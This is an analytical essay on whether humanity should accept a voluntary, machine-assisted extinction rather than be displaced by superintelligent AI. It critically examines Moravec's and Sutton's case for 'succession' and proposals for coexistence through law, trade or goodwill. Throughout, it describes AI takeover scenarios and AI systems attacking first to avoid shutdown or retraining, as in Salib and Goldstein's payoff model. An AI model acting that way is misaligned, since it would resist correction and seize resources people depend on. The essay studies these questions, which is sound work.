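# Whether Humanity Should Accept a Graceful Extinction Rather Than Be Forcibly Displaced by Machines

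## The outcomes being compared

Machines may one day surpass people at every kind of thinking and planning used to run the world. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that humanity could not then keep its place by force, and could choose only how it ends. If they are right, should humanity accept a graceful extinction, one it chooses and that kills nobody, rather than wait for machines to displace it against its will?

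Two futures illustrate the choice. In one, people all over the world decide to have no more children. Machines take over the farms, power stations and hospitals as the workforce ages, and they keep the remaining people fed and safe until the last one dies, a little over a century after the decision. In the other, machines take the land, energy and water they need for their own purposes. People object, and some fight. Many die, and the survivors live on whatever the machines leave.

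The kind of machine usually at issue is a superintelligence, one that far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes this definition from the mathematician I. J. Good. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good expected such a machine to design better ones and leave human intelligence far behind.

### What "human extinction" can mean

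A species is extinct, in the ordinary biological sense, when its last member has died. The philosopher Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, calls the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens* "terminal extinction" and distinguishes it from two other meanings of "human extinction". In a "final extinction", our species disappears and leaves no successors. In a "normative extinction", there are successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

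Torres illustrates the difference with a stock example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which kills everyone for raw material. That would be a terminal extinction but not a final one, because the AI would continue to exist after us. It would be a normative extinction for anyone who thinks a future of paperclips has no value.

The answer depends on which sense of extinction is used. Both futures above leave machines running, so neither is a final extinction. The chosen ending is a terminal extinction, and the violent one is terminal only if the survivors die out too. Whether either is a normative extinction depends on what the machines are like. Two people who agree that humanity must avoid extinction can therefore disagree about the chosen ending. Someone who cares about *Homo sapiens* as such will see a loss in it, while someone who cares only about final and normative extinction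 might not.

Some definitions of "humanity" could include machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, biological or not. Torres (2025) points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that if an AI exterminated our species and took its place, the AI would be part of "humanity" under Bostrom's definition. Humanity would therefore not have gone extinct, though the deaths of more than eight billion people would still be a catastrophe.

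Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, instead defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity ends if machines replace people, even machines that can do everything people do. It can also end while people are still alive, as when a last man and woman can feed themselves but cannot rebuild a population, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason, or every life is wretched. The definition captures much of what people fear losing, but it would count a conquered population living in misery as already extinct, so one could no longer ask whether extinction is better or worse than conquest. To keep those outcomes separate, this report uses "extinction" without an adjective in the biological sense, meaning that no living *Homo sapiens* remain. "Successors" means the machine beings that would take humanity's place afterwards.

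Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process by which a species ends, from being extinct, the state that follows, much as dying differs from being dead. A peaceful dying-out and a massacre of everyone are different ways of going extinct, but both can lead to the same state, in which machines have replaced humans. Philosophers disagree about whether that state adds anything to the badness of the process.

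If people stopped having children and had no artificial means of reproduction, it would also become too late to reconsider decades before the last death. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a population unable to reproduce is not yet extinct, and that concluding it will die out requires further assumptions about biology and technology. Torres notes that estimates of the smallest viable human population range from 150 to 40,000 people.

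### The outcomes

A graceful extinction is the end of the human species by its own choice, without killing, usually by having fewer or no children. It resembles what the philosopher David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, calls a "dying-extinction" rather than a "killing-extinction". Torres describes this as roughly the difference between a voluntary and an involuntary ending. Not everyone has to agree, because a population whose fertility stays below replacement will eventually disappear even if some people keep having children.

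A graceful extinction involves no killing or force, but it is not necessarily comfortable. Benatar himself worries that the last generation might live so miserably that creating a few more people to ease the decline could be justified. An assisted extinction is a graceful extinction in which machines address this worry by providing care, comfort and order for the last human generations. The first of the two futures above is an assisted extinction.

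In a transition, humans change into something else instead of simply ending. They might merge with machines, alter their bodies until they form a new species, or upload their minds to computers that reproduce the workings of their brains. Torres imagines genetically modified "posthumans" arising over one or two generations, after which the remaining *Homo sapiens* die out. That is a terminal extinction, although many of its advocates would never call it one. Bostrom thinks it might be very desirable for a species to change itself beyond biological recognition. Finneron-Burns would say that humanity had ended in a world of uploads.

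Coexistence means that humans survive beside more capable machines, with lives and some resources of their own. Torres mentions the possibility that successors keep leftover humans in a pen like sheep, or in their homes like dogs. Those humans would survive, but this would not be coexistence, because they would own nothing and could make few plans without their keepers' permission.

Disempowerment is the loss of humanity's control over its future, with or without extinction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls humans disempowered when they cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. It distinguishes a relative form, in which people stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks, from an absolute form, in which people struggle to meet basic needs within a wealthy machine economy. Relative disempowerment is compatible with coexistence,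 but absolute disempowerment hardly is, because people lose the resources that coexistence requires.

People lose control in either form, so control also needs a definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control comes in degrees, since a person or group can have it at one level and lack it at another. Oddly, under this definition, a humanity that chose to end and managed it as planned would be in control of its future until nobody was left to have goals. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back, which excludes handing over decisions that people could take back tomorrow.

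Forcible displacement is the loss of humanity's place, resources or lives to machines against its will, whether or not every human dies. The clearest example is AI takeover, which Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* describes as AI systems seizing power in a way that disempowers humans. As Chin and colleagues summarise his account, this can happen through domination, where the systems actively exercise power over people. It can also happen in two ways that don't look much like a conquest: incapacitation, where the systems undermine people's power to get what they want, and disenfranchisement, where they play the key role in settling humanity's future.

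| Outcome | Who decides | By what means | Does anyone die early? | What comes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graceful extinction | Humans | Few or no births | Nobody dies by violence; hardship could shorten some lives | No humans; machines carry on |
| Assisted extinction | Humans | Few or no births, with machines providing care and order | No, if the care is good | No humans; machines carry on |
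| Transition | Humans, if each person is free to refuse | Merger, uploading or radical enhancement | Perhaps, if uploading kills the original person | Changed beings, possibly beside unchanged humans |
| Coexistence | Humans and machines together, or machines that choose to leave humans room | Agreement, law or restraint | No | Humans with lives and resources of their own, beside machines |
| Disempowerment | Sometimes machines, sometimes nobody | Seizure of power, or many small transfers of it | Not necessarily | Machines in control, with or without humans |
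| Forcible displacement | Machines, or the people who direct them | Violence, threats, or taking what humans need | Often, but not by definition | Machines in control, with or without humans |

The rows overlap, disempowerment most of all, since humans could be disempowered under several of the other outcomes. The last column also shows that a gentler ending can be the more complete one. A graceful extinction kills nobody but, if it succeeds, eventually leaves no humans, whereas forcible displacement might kill many people and still leave millions alive. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human populations are scattered and differ in how far they depend on infrastructure, so even the collapse of civilisation would not by itself eliminate the species. Anyone who predicts that machines would kill everyone therefore has to explain why no group would survive.

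### Three questions that often run together

Whether machines will displace humanity, whether that would be bad, and whether humans should agree to it are separate questions, but a writer can answer all three in one sentence. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Torres quotes, wrote of himself that he "cheerfully concludes" that humanity has less than a hundred years left and then offers ideas for helping it on its way out. He makes a forecast with the hundred years, a value judgment with "cheerfully", and a proposal for action with the offer of help.

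Knowing which outcome someone expects from AI reveals little about whether they would welcome it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an "extinction doctrine", whose adherents predict that humanity will lose control of superintelligent AI. They share much of Moravec's forecast, but they regard the result as a catastrophe, while he is cheerful about it. The paper also describes a "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will take over some or most human tasks without causing extinction. Its proponents range from highly optimistic to pessimistic about the effects on society.

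The philosopher Dietrich recommends human extinction without relying on the forecast that machines will displace us. In *After The Humans Are Gone*, he argues that the best thing for humans and for the rest of life on Earth would be to develop intelligent machines and then bring about our own extinction. He presents this as worth doing, whereas the claim that humans should lose gracefully because they will lose anyway depends on the forecast being true.

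The questions are harder to separate in live debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down what speakers say about AI risk into chains of reasoning, and one dispute it identifies is whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor. Five speakers predicted that superintelligent AI would make humans safer by solving existential threats such as engineered pathogens. Four argued that AI would carry life from Earth into space, where fragile biological humans could not go. These four were partly making a prediction and partly proposing to value Earth-origin life in place of the human species, so a reply to one argument may not answer the other.

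Deciding how good or bad human extinction would be does not settle what humans should agree to. People who think it would be a terrible loss might still consent to it because they believe every alternative is worse. Others might refuse out of loyalty to one another, even if they think the world would be no worse without humans.

### Two hard cases

In one outcome, humanity loses control slowly and without force. Kulveit and colleagues describe this process, in which firms, governments and private people hand work and decisions to AI because it does them better or more cheaply, and the machines make no coordinated attempt to seize power. People take each step freely, but nobody chooses the overall result. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that at an early stage of this process, people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before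 they compete with autonomous AI, and that those teams may win even where their work departs from human values.

This is clearly disempowerment. Whether it is also forcible displacement depends on the words "against its will", since the definition does not mention violence. It seems reasonable to say that people are being displaced against their will once they try to take decisions back and find that they cannot, even if no violence is used. If they could still reverse the arrangement but prefer not to, they have given something up, but nobody has displaced them by force. The distinction is less clear if the machines also shape what people want, as Kulveit and colleagues fear they might through their influence on culture. A population could then be content because the process that disempowered it had made it so, and it would be unclear whether the displacement was against its will.

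The other case is an ending that people agree to under threat. Machines announce that in thirty years they will take all farmland, and that until then they will look after anyone who has no children. A majority votes to accept. Births stop, nobody is killed, and the machines keep their word. Judged by its means and aftermath, this is an assisted extinction. But the machines set the options and made one of them unbearable. If people would have refused without the threat, the outcome is a forcible displacement carried out by peaceful means, not a graceful extinction, despite the vote. This classification leaves open whether consent under threat has any moral weight.

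Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone that procreation is wrong, after which the species dies out over 120 years. This ending is graceful if the superintelligence uses good arguments and no coercion, because humanity still makes the choice. If it manipulates people instead, it takes the decision away from them without making any threat. In another case, no machine threatens or persuades anyone, but people stop having children because they expect competition with machines to ruin their descendants' lives. This meets the definition of a graceful extinction because nobody has imposed terms on them, even though they would have chosen differently in better circumstances. People who claim that a weaker species can choose only how it ends do not always specify whether they mean this situation or one in which machines issue an ultimatum.

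## The argument that a weaker species can only choose how it ends

According to the argument from weakness, a species that cannot hold its place by force should choose a gentle ending over a forced one. Five premises lead to that advice:

1. People will build machines more capable than humans.
2. The more capable come to hold resources and power.
3. The weaker species cannot keep its place by force.
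4. No stable arrangement protects the weaker species.
5. An ending that the weaker species accepts is less bad than one that the stronger imposes.

So humanity should accept a graceful extinction.

This numbered version is a reconstruction, because the writers closest to the argument give only parts of it. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton both forecast that machines will succeed humanity and welcome it, but neither bases his case on people giving up children. *What do we do about the inevitable*, an online forum discussion, contains a blunter version. One contributor compares AI to a baby with enormous powers and suggests keeping it away from real controls for as long as possible. After that, the contributor can only hope that it will handle humanity's extinction "at least with some respect". Premise 5 differs from this hope because it concerns what humans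 agree to rather than how machines will behave.

Premises 1 to 4 are forecasts, which evidence could support or undermine. Premise 5 is a value judgment, and the conclusion is a claim about what people should do.

### Moravec and the retirement of the human race

Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) predicts that the human race will be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Moravec starts from the fact that humans pass on culture as well as genes. People store more and more of that culture outside their bodies, in libraries and computers, but living people are still needed to carry it on. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next, leaving human DNA "out of a job" and displacing humans without a war.

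Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, describes a gentler sequence. He expected robots to reason as well as people by about 2040 and eventually to do nearly all the work. Governments would tax the robot-run companies and pay the money out as pensions, lowering the retirement age until it reached birth. Humans would keep control because only they could vote. Engineers would build robots that enjoyed serving, and would write human rights and antitrust law into each company's governing software. If a company went rogue, the law-abiding ones would suppress it. Anyone who wanted to grow far beyond human limits would have to give up legal standing as a human and leave Earth, with a severance payment to start a homestead in space.

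Moravec calls this humanity's "long, comfortable retirement". Humans are cared for as they might be in an assisted extinction, but nothing in the retirement ends the species. The danger comes later from space, where companies have moved their research. When some of the parent firms fail, their research divisions, free of taxes and human customers, redesign themselves until the built-in laws no longer constrain them. In the competition that follows, stronger entities eat weaker ones for their matter and energy, and Moravec thinks being eaten may become routine for humans who stay too long on Earth before transforming themselves. In his account, comfortable dependence therefore leads to forcible displacement, except for those who transform themselves and leave in time.

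Moravec did not claim that the comfortable period would be secure. In *Superhumanism*, a magazine profile from the 1990s, Platt suggested to him that a second set of rules to catch robots that broke the first still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, adding that everything would depend on how people made the machines and the laws that controlled them. His agreement supports premise 4, but the rest of his answer is hard to reconcile with the idea that humans can choose only how they end, since he thought crafting those laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

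Moravec states his recommendation most clearly in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson circulated on a mailing list, in *Re: Moravec article available* (2000): "Since change is inevitable, I think we should embrace rather than retard it." He argues there that nothing survives in the long run without changing in directions it did not choose, because competitors keep raising the standard, and that whatever a person or species started with gradually wears away. He concludes that it ultimately makes no difference whether machines carry on our heritage alone or alongside copies of human minds, since the universe would shape both into the same thing. Embracing change would improve our odds of surviving from day to day, bring discoveries sooner and prepare us for competition, but we would lose our present nature faster.

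These benefits go to beings who survive by changing, so they are reasons for a transition rather than for extinction. The claim that it makes no ultimate difference also concerns only the distant results. Two histories could converge after a million years and still differ enormously for people living through the next hundred, who might retire in comfort in one and starve in the other.

Moravec also wavers on whether people have a choice. In remarks from Platt's profile that Elon University reproduces, he says progress is "inflicted on people" much as evolution is. He then says he only wants to give people a choice. They can buy a housecleaning robot or not, and later upgrade to one that learns. But if millions of households buy robots just to clean their floors, those purchases might add up to humanity losing its place without anyone having agreed to it, as in the slow loss of control that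 Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Sutton's case for succession

Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, set out a four-part case for "succession" in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He argues first that no government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and that people do not agree on how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence. Fourth, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power over time. He concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans augmented by AI.

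The claim about politics matters because discovering how intelligence works does not force anyone to build a superintelligence, and a united humanity could decide against it. Sutton says humanity is not united. Together with his claims about research, this supports premise 1. His claim about power is premise 2, and none of the four steps supports the remaining premises. He also allows for augmented humans, which leaves room for a transition, so all four steps could be right without humans dying out.

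Sutton at first separates his forecast from his view of its value. He tells Patel that succession could go well or badly, then encourages people to think positively about it. He says that understanding intelligence would be a triumph for science and the humanities and, from "the point of view of the universe", would open a new age. Plants, animals and people reproduce without understanding how their own minds work, he argues, whereas designed machines could understand and redesign themselves. He thinks people can choose whether to regard such machines as offspring to be proud of or strangers to dread. Sutton is recommending an attitude here, which someone could adopt without doing anything to bring succession about.

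Patel accepts all four steps but still resists the attitude. He says that if we learned the next generation of humans would be Nazis, we would not feel comfortable handing them power merely because they were human. Sutton answers that most people have little influence over the world as it is, that humanity's record is poor, and that we should not feel entitled to have things our way because we were here first. These are fair reasons to be modest about what any one person can control, but they give no reason to prefer one successor to another, which was Patel's worry.

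Sutton comes closest to premise 5 when he says that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", but he was discussing how societies should change, not comparing two ways of going extinct. The remark is also hard to reconcile with his forecast that succession will come whether or not people agree, since people could then volunteer for particular changes along the way but not for succession itself.

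Sutton's other talks vary in emphasis. In his undated slides *Creating Human-level AI*, he called for sharing power with AI through social, legal, political and cultural mechanisms, and expected "conventional humans" to become less important. In a 2023 talk reported in Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he urged people not to resist the rise of AI. He suggested treating some AI systems as citizens who could have different goals from ours and still live with us peacefully, and warned that systems held in an inferior position might assert themselves as our "successors". In September 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he again presented the four steps as tenets of realistic forecasting and urged people to embrace AI with courage and pride.

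Sutton gave the same advice in February 2026, writing in *The future of AI* that AI can be viewed as the universe's inevitable next big step, "in which case it should be embraced" (Sutton, 2026). In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an investor asked him whether humans would become irrelevant if his company succeeded, but he replied, "I don't think that's true at all", and predicted a more exciting world for humans. Someone who accepts the argument from weakness can cite Sutton's forecast, but Sutton does not endorse human extinction in these talks.

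### Whether anyone could stop it

Calling superintelligence inevitable could mean that people will very probably build it, or that nothing anyone does could prevent it. Sutton's slides support only the first claim. He answers the question of whether AI will inevitably happen with no if we destroy ourselves first, and otherwise "Very probably, say 90%", because each improvement brings benefits and preventing it would require too many independent actors to hold back. He also gives a 10% chance that human-level AI never arrives.

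The difference matters because the argument from weakness leaves humanity no choice except how it ends. If people could refrain from building superintelligence but probably won't, they do have another choice, though they are likely to choose badly. That may be just as dangerous, but the sensible advice would be to make restraint more likely.

Competition is the best reason to think companies and governments won't refrain from developing these machines. A company that stops may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, and a government that restrains its own companies may fear that another state will get ahead. Each could want everyone to stop and still have reason to carry on while the others do. In September 2026, for example, President Trump said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

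Anthony Aguirre rejects this argument in Keep the Future Human's *The choice before us* (2025), where he calls inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate". He thinks that AI already competes with humans at many intellectual tasks, but that nobody needs to build AI that humans cannot compete with. He proposes hard global limits that would keep AI's general ability at roughly the human level while leaving a large industry free to make useful tools. He thinks this would take international cooperation, though less than people tend to suppose. Humanity could still decide to go further later, with strong guarantees of safety, but it might be unable to take back power from a superintelligence. Al-Rodhan makes a similar point about timing in *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity*, saying that we may be the last species of our kind with the opportunity to choose a different path.

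Leading AI companies showed in 2026 that they can stop training, at least for a while. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic reported pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, to last until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. These pauses count against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible, because both companies had rivals when they stopped. They are weak evidence that humanity could avoid superintelligence altogether, because each company paused only its own work, for safety reasons, and intended to resume, whereas a lasting ban would have to bind every capable developer, including those that do not exist yet.

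The forecast also becomes more likely to come true over time, because a developer has to break a ban only once. Moravec estimated in 1994 that machine calculation had improved about a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. If computing continues to get cheaper, more groups will become able to defy a ban. But even a ban that lasted only fifty years would let two more generations live their lives and give researchers time to look for a safe way of going further.

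Sutton's politics also complicate his forecast. In a 2025 speech, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*, he grouped letters calling for a pause with other attempts at centralised control and argued for "decentralized cooperation" instead. There are serious reasons to distrust centralised control, but his forecast starts from the fact that humanity has no common authority or purpose, and he advises against creating one to restrain AI. To the extent that people follow this advice, they help make the forecast come true. Aguirre fears that talk of inevitability has much the same effect, because he thinks it leaves people unable to see the alternatives.

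Premise 1 therefore looks like a reasonable forecast over a long enough period, but nobody has shown that it must come true. As long as people have not built the machines, the advice to accept extinction is premature.

### What "more capable" has to mean

Whether premise 2 is true depends on what the machines are more capable of. Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". But achieving a goal can also take land, energy, money, legal rights and allies. A machine might be better than everyone at mathematics and still own nothing, just as the most gifted scientists rarely govern countries.

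If "more capable" means better at getting whatever one wants in the world, including power, then premise 2 is nearly certain, because machines that want power will tend to get it. But premise 1 then becomes a much bolder forecast. People would have to build a machine that not only surpasses us at research and planning but also has its own aims, benefits from more resources, and can act to get them. An argument that uses the modest meaning in premise 1 and the broad meaning in premise 2 does not show that humans will lose power.

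People could also hand power to machines that never sought it. Woodhouse, in *The Slow Way*, quotes Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, as saying that if AI gets capable enough, "there won't be anything that only humans can do". Workers who can strike and soldiers who can refuse to fight have power because others need them. If nobody needs them, they lose that power, even if every machine is perfectly obedient. But in this case the machines' owners might gain power before the machines did, and the outcome would depend on law, taxation and who can vote.

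In Moravec's retirement plan, robots are far more capable than humans but cannot vote, and humans live by taxing them. Sutton thinks such plans will backfire. In his slides he calls them slavery and warns that "super-intelligent slaves" would be "super-intelligent adversaries". But he defines a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody forced them. Moravec's robots want to serve, so they do not fit this definition, though creating them might be wrong for other reasons. Whether they would rebel depends on whether engineers can reliably give machines the desires they intend, and Moravec expected occasional rogues.

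### Displaced species and conquered peoples

Much of the support for Premise 3 comes from history. Aguirre says that humans last shared the Earth with other minds that spoke and made technology about 40,000 years ago, in Ice Age Europe. The Neanderthals went extinct, "wholly or in part" because of our species. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher who debated Sutton in 2023, said there are virtually no cases in the historical record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, according to Rifat.

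Agüera y Arcas is right if he means deliberate campaigns by one species to kill off another because it is less intelligent. But humans have driven many animals extinct by hunting them, clearing their habitats or bringing in predators, often without intending to, and the animals could not defend themselves. Premise 3 requires only that the machines want what humans live on and that humans cannot stop them, whether or not the machines hate humans.

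*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, usefully looks beyond conquests to a wider range of conflicts. Agents with clashing goals, whether different species or different groups of humans, have often settled into arrangements that were not catastrophic for either side. The essay therefore predicts that even an AI with goals unlike ours would most likely cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us. But many human groups that reached a settlement needed one another's trade or feared one another's weapons, and a machine far ahead of us might have neither reason. An AI that ignored us could also still harm us, as people harm animals when they clear a forest.

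Conquered peoples are a poor match for premise 3, though they provide some of its most painful examples. Their conquerors were the same species and won through better weapons, disease, or alliances with their victims' enemies, not through superior intelligence. Some peoples were wiped out, but many survived terrible losses, and some later regained land or rights through courts, votes and protest. These cases show that the stronger party can do enormous harm to the weaker, but also that a people beaten by force can still have a future that voluntary extinction would have taken from them.

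Humans would also be unusual in having designed their rivals. Neanderthals had no say in what *Homo sapiens* would want, and no conquered people chose its conquerors' values. Machines will depend at first on power stations and factories that people run, so humans are not yet the weaker party in a contest of force. Premise 3 may become true later, as machines take over that work.

Even then, the weaker side may have allies. Moravec expected humans to pay some robot companies to restrain others, much as a small state may rely on a powerful ally. This could work while the machines have competing interests and some gain from dealing with humans. It would fail if they joined forces, or if the protectors concluded that they could take what they were guarding. Premise 3 is therefore most convincing if machines already run the economy and have no strong reason to side with people. It is much less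 convincing for the world in which humanity would have to decide whether to stop having children.

### From "it will happen" to "we should agree"

Even if premises 1 to 4 are true, it does not follow that humanity should agree to anything. Every person will die, but that is no reason to welcome death at thirty or hasten it. Moravec goes from "change is inevitable" to "we should embrace" it, and Sutton goes from calling a step inevitable to saying that people should meet it with pride. Both need a further reason to think that embracing the change would be good.

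If the outcome is fixed in every detail, accepting it is as pointless as resisting it. If acceptance would change something, such as how many people suffer, then the outcome is not completely fixed, and humans might also be able to change how soon machines displace them and how many people survive. Anyone who recommends acceptance has to say what it would achieve that other responses would not.

Premise 5 is meant to supply that reason, but it needs more support. The forecasts show only that humanity would lose its place, and forcible displacement can leave survivors, while a graceful extinction leaves none. The comparison in premise 5 therefore works only if displacement would also end humanity or would be worse than extinction. It must also cover everything that matters about the two outcomes. A peaceful ending spares people violence, but it also means that later generations never exist,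 and premise 5 does not settle whether that is a loss. Even if graceful extinction were the less bad outcome, people might have no right to impose it on those who refuse, or might be wrong to choose it for other reasons. If the forced ending is only probable, the comparison must also account for the chance that it never happens.

A graceful extinction would also take too long to finish before the machines arrive. Sutton's slides gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. If births had stopped in 2026, the youngest people would then be fourteen. If machines took power soon afterwards, a peaceful ending would still need about another century, during which an ageing and shrinking population would live under machines that could seize its land and energy at any time. The plan would work only if the machines left people alone, or looked after them, until the last one died.

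Machines that could be relied on to care for the last humans for a century would be keeping to a stable arrangement that protects a weaker species, which premise 4 rules out. A defender of the argument could reply that a promise to a shrinking population takes fewer resources each year and eventually expires, whereas a promise to a lasting population has no end. That difference is real, but it suggests that the obstacle to protecting humans is the resources required, not their weakness. Small populations with modest needs might then be able to last as well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another online essay, allows for something like this, with weaker minds keeping some autonomy in a world shaped by a superintelligence. The defender therefore has to explain why machines that would care for the last humans would not also leave room for further generations.

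## Whether coexistence or merger would avoid the choice

Humanity has to choose between a graceful ending and a forced one only if no third outcome can last. People who reject the choice usually propose coexistence or merger with the machines.

### Law and trade

Weak parties live among strong ones all the time. The rest of society could easily kill any one person and take her house, yet she does not fear this, because courts and police protect her and her neighbours want the same protection for themselves. Many retired people do no paid work and live on savings, investments and pensions that the law secures. Some defenders of coexistence expect humanity to live in much the same way, owning land and shares in an economy that machines run.

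One weakness in the comparison is that workers who respect a pensioner's property expect to grow old themselves, whereas no machine expects to become human. Machines might still have a reason to respect human property if they own property and differ in strength, because a machine that helped rob humans for being weak would set a precedent that stronger machines could use against it. But people have often protected property among themselves while taking land from outsiders, and machines could do the same to us.

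A lawyer and a philosopher, Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a firmer reason in trade. They consider an AI that has goals in conflict with ours, can plan, and could do serious damage in a fight without being sure to win it. Under present law, it belongs to the company that built it. The company would want to shut it down or retrain it, which would stop it from achieving its goals, so each side has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with invented payoffs:

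| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although they could have got 3,000 by leaving each other alone. A promise not to switch the AI off would not help much, because people could break it later and the AI would know that.

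Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them. A court can enforce an ordinary bargain, such as computing power in return for a cancer cure, but it could not enforce a peace treaty between humanity and AI, because after a betrayal there would be nobody left to sue. In their model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side and can be repeated, while a successful attack is worth 5,000 once and ends the game. After 1,667 bargains, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

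This sum gives gains in the distant future the same weight as gains today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but if the discounting were heavy enough, no number of exchanges would be enough. If each exchange is worth only a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. Two sides that trade thousands of times a year could easily meet that condition. They could not meet it if they thought trade was likely to end soon, and a machine that expects to have no use for people in ten years has much less to lose by attacking now.

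Much depends on whether people would stay useful to machines. Salib and Goldstein address this with the economic idea of comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. A machine could likewise hire people for work that it does better itself, if it has something more valuable to do. Since it can copy itself, it would run short of chips or energy rather than time. A machine short of chips could gain by paying people to look after its servers, because people do not need chips to live. But people do need energy, so a machine short of it would have reason to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

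Even an AI that was short of chips might not pay people enough to live on, because comparative advantage guarantees only that both sides can gain from some exchange. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, warn that wages could fall towards the cost of running a machine, which may be less than a human needs to survive. Salib and Goldstein think that people could become rich, because working chips would be so valuable to the AI. That seems right only while the AI has no cheaper way to get the work done, and it might be able to build robots that would do it for less.

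Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded see less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these cases could all hurt each other. Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights would not restrain an AI that could win a war without losses and needed nothing from people. They would also deny AI systems the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep secrets, since each of these could upset the balance of power. People can deny these rights only while they still have power themselves. Trade could therefore keep the peace between humans and moderately stronger machines, but it would do much less for the species in the argument from weakness, which can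 no longer fight back.

### Goodwill at very low cost

Machines that had nothing to gain from people might keep them alive anyway, out of mild concern. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares this with how people would probably feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Few of us would let it die out if we could save it safely and easily. Machines that learned from human writing might end up with at least that much concern for us, and acting on it would become easier as they grew richer and had less to fear. The essay also counts our uselessness in our favour, because people treat factory-farmed animals badly to get something out of them, and a superintelligence would want nothing we could produce.

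Trade would protect people while machines need human labour, and goodwill would protect them best once machines are so rich that supporting us takes almost none of their resources. The period in between may be the most dangerous, because machines would no longer need our work but would still want the land and energy we use. One reader of the essay worries about a superintelligence that finds it efficient to turn the Earth's biosphere into computing hardware and is too impatient to work around us.

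Another reader imagines machines enclosing the sun in solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would take about as small a share of their wealth as a couple of dollars takes of a billionaire's, yet billionaires do not give a couple of dollars to everyone who could use them. The author replies that billionaires cannot afford to meet every small claim of this kind, whereas humanity as a whole is a single, conspicuous case. That reply is reasonable, but our survival would then depend on the machines having a faint preference for sparing us, which nobody yet knows how to instil or check for. The survivors would also be permanently powerless, since they could never gather enough resources to catch up.

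### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that human institutions would protect us while machines took over the work. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve us largely because they cannot run without us. In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. Companies supply people with coffee because people have money, which they have mainly because companies need their labour. States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to educate the population and share power with it. Rulers who can fund themselves from oil have less reason to do either, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments that fund themselves by taxing AI companies.

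One remedy, which Moravec imagined, is for governments to tax the machines and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who had lost their influence over the economy would then depend completely on the state, just when the state stopped depending on them. They also doubt that owning capital would be enough to preserve people's influence, and cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

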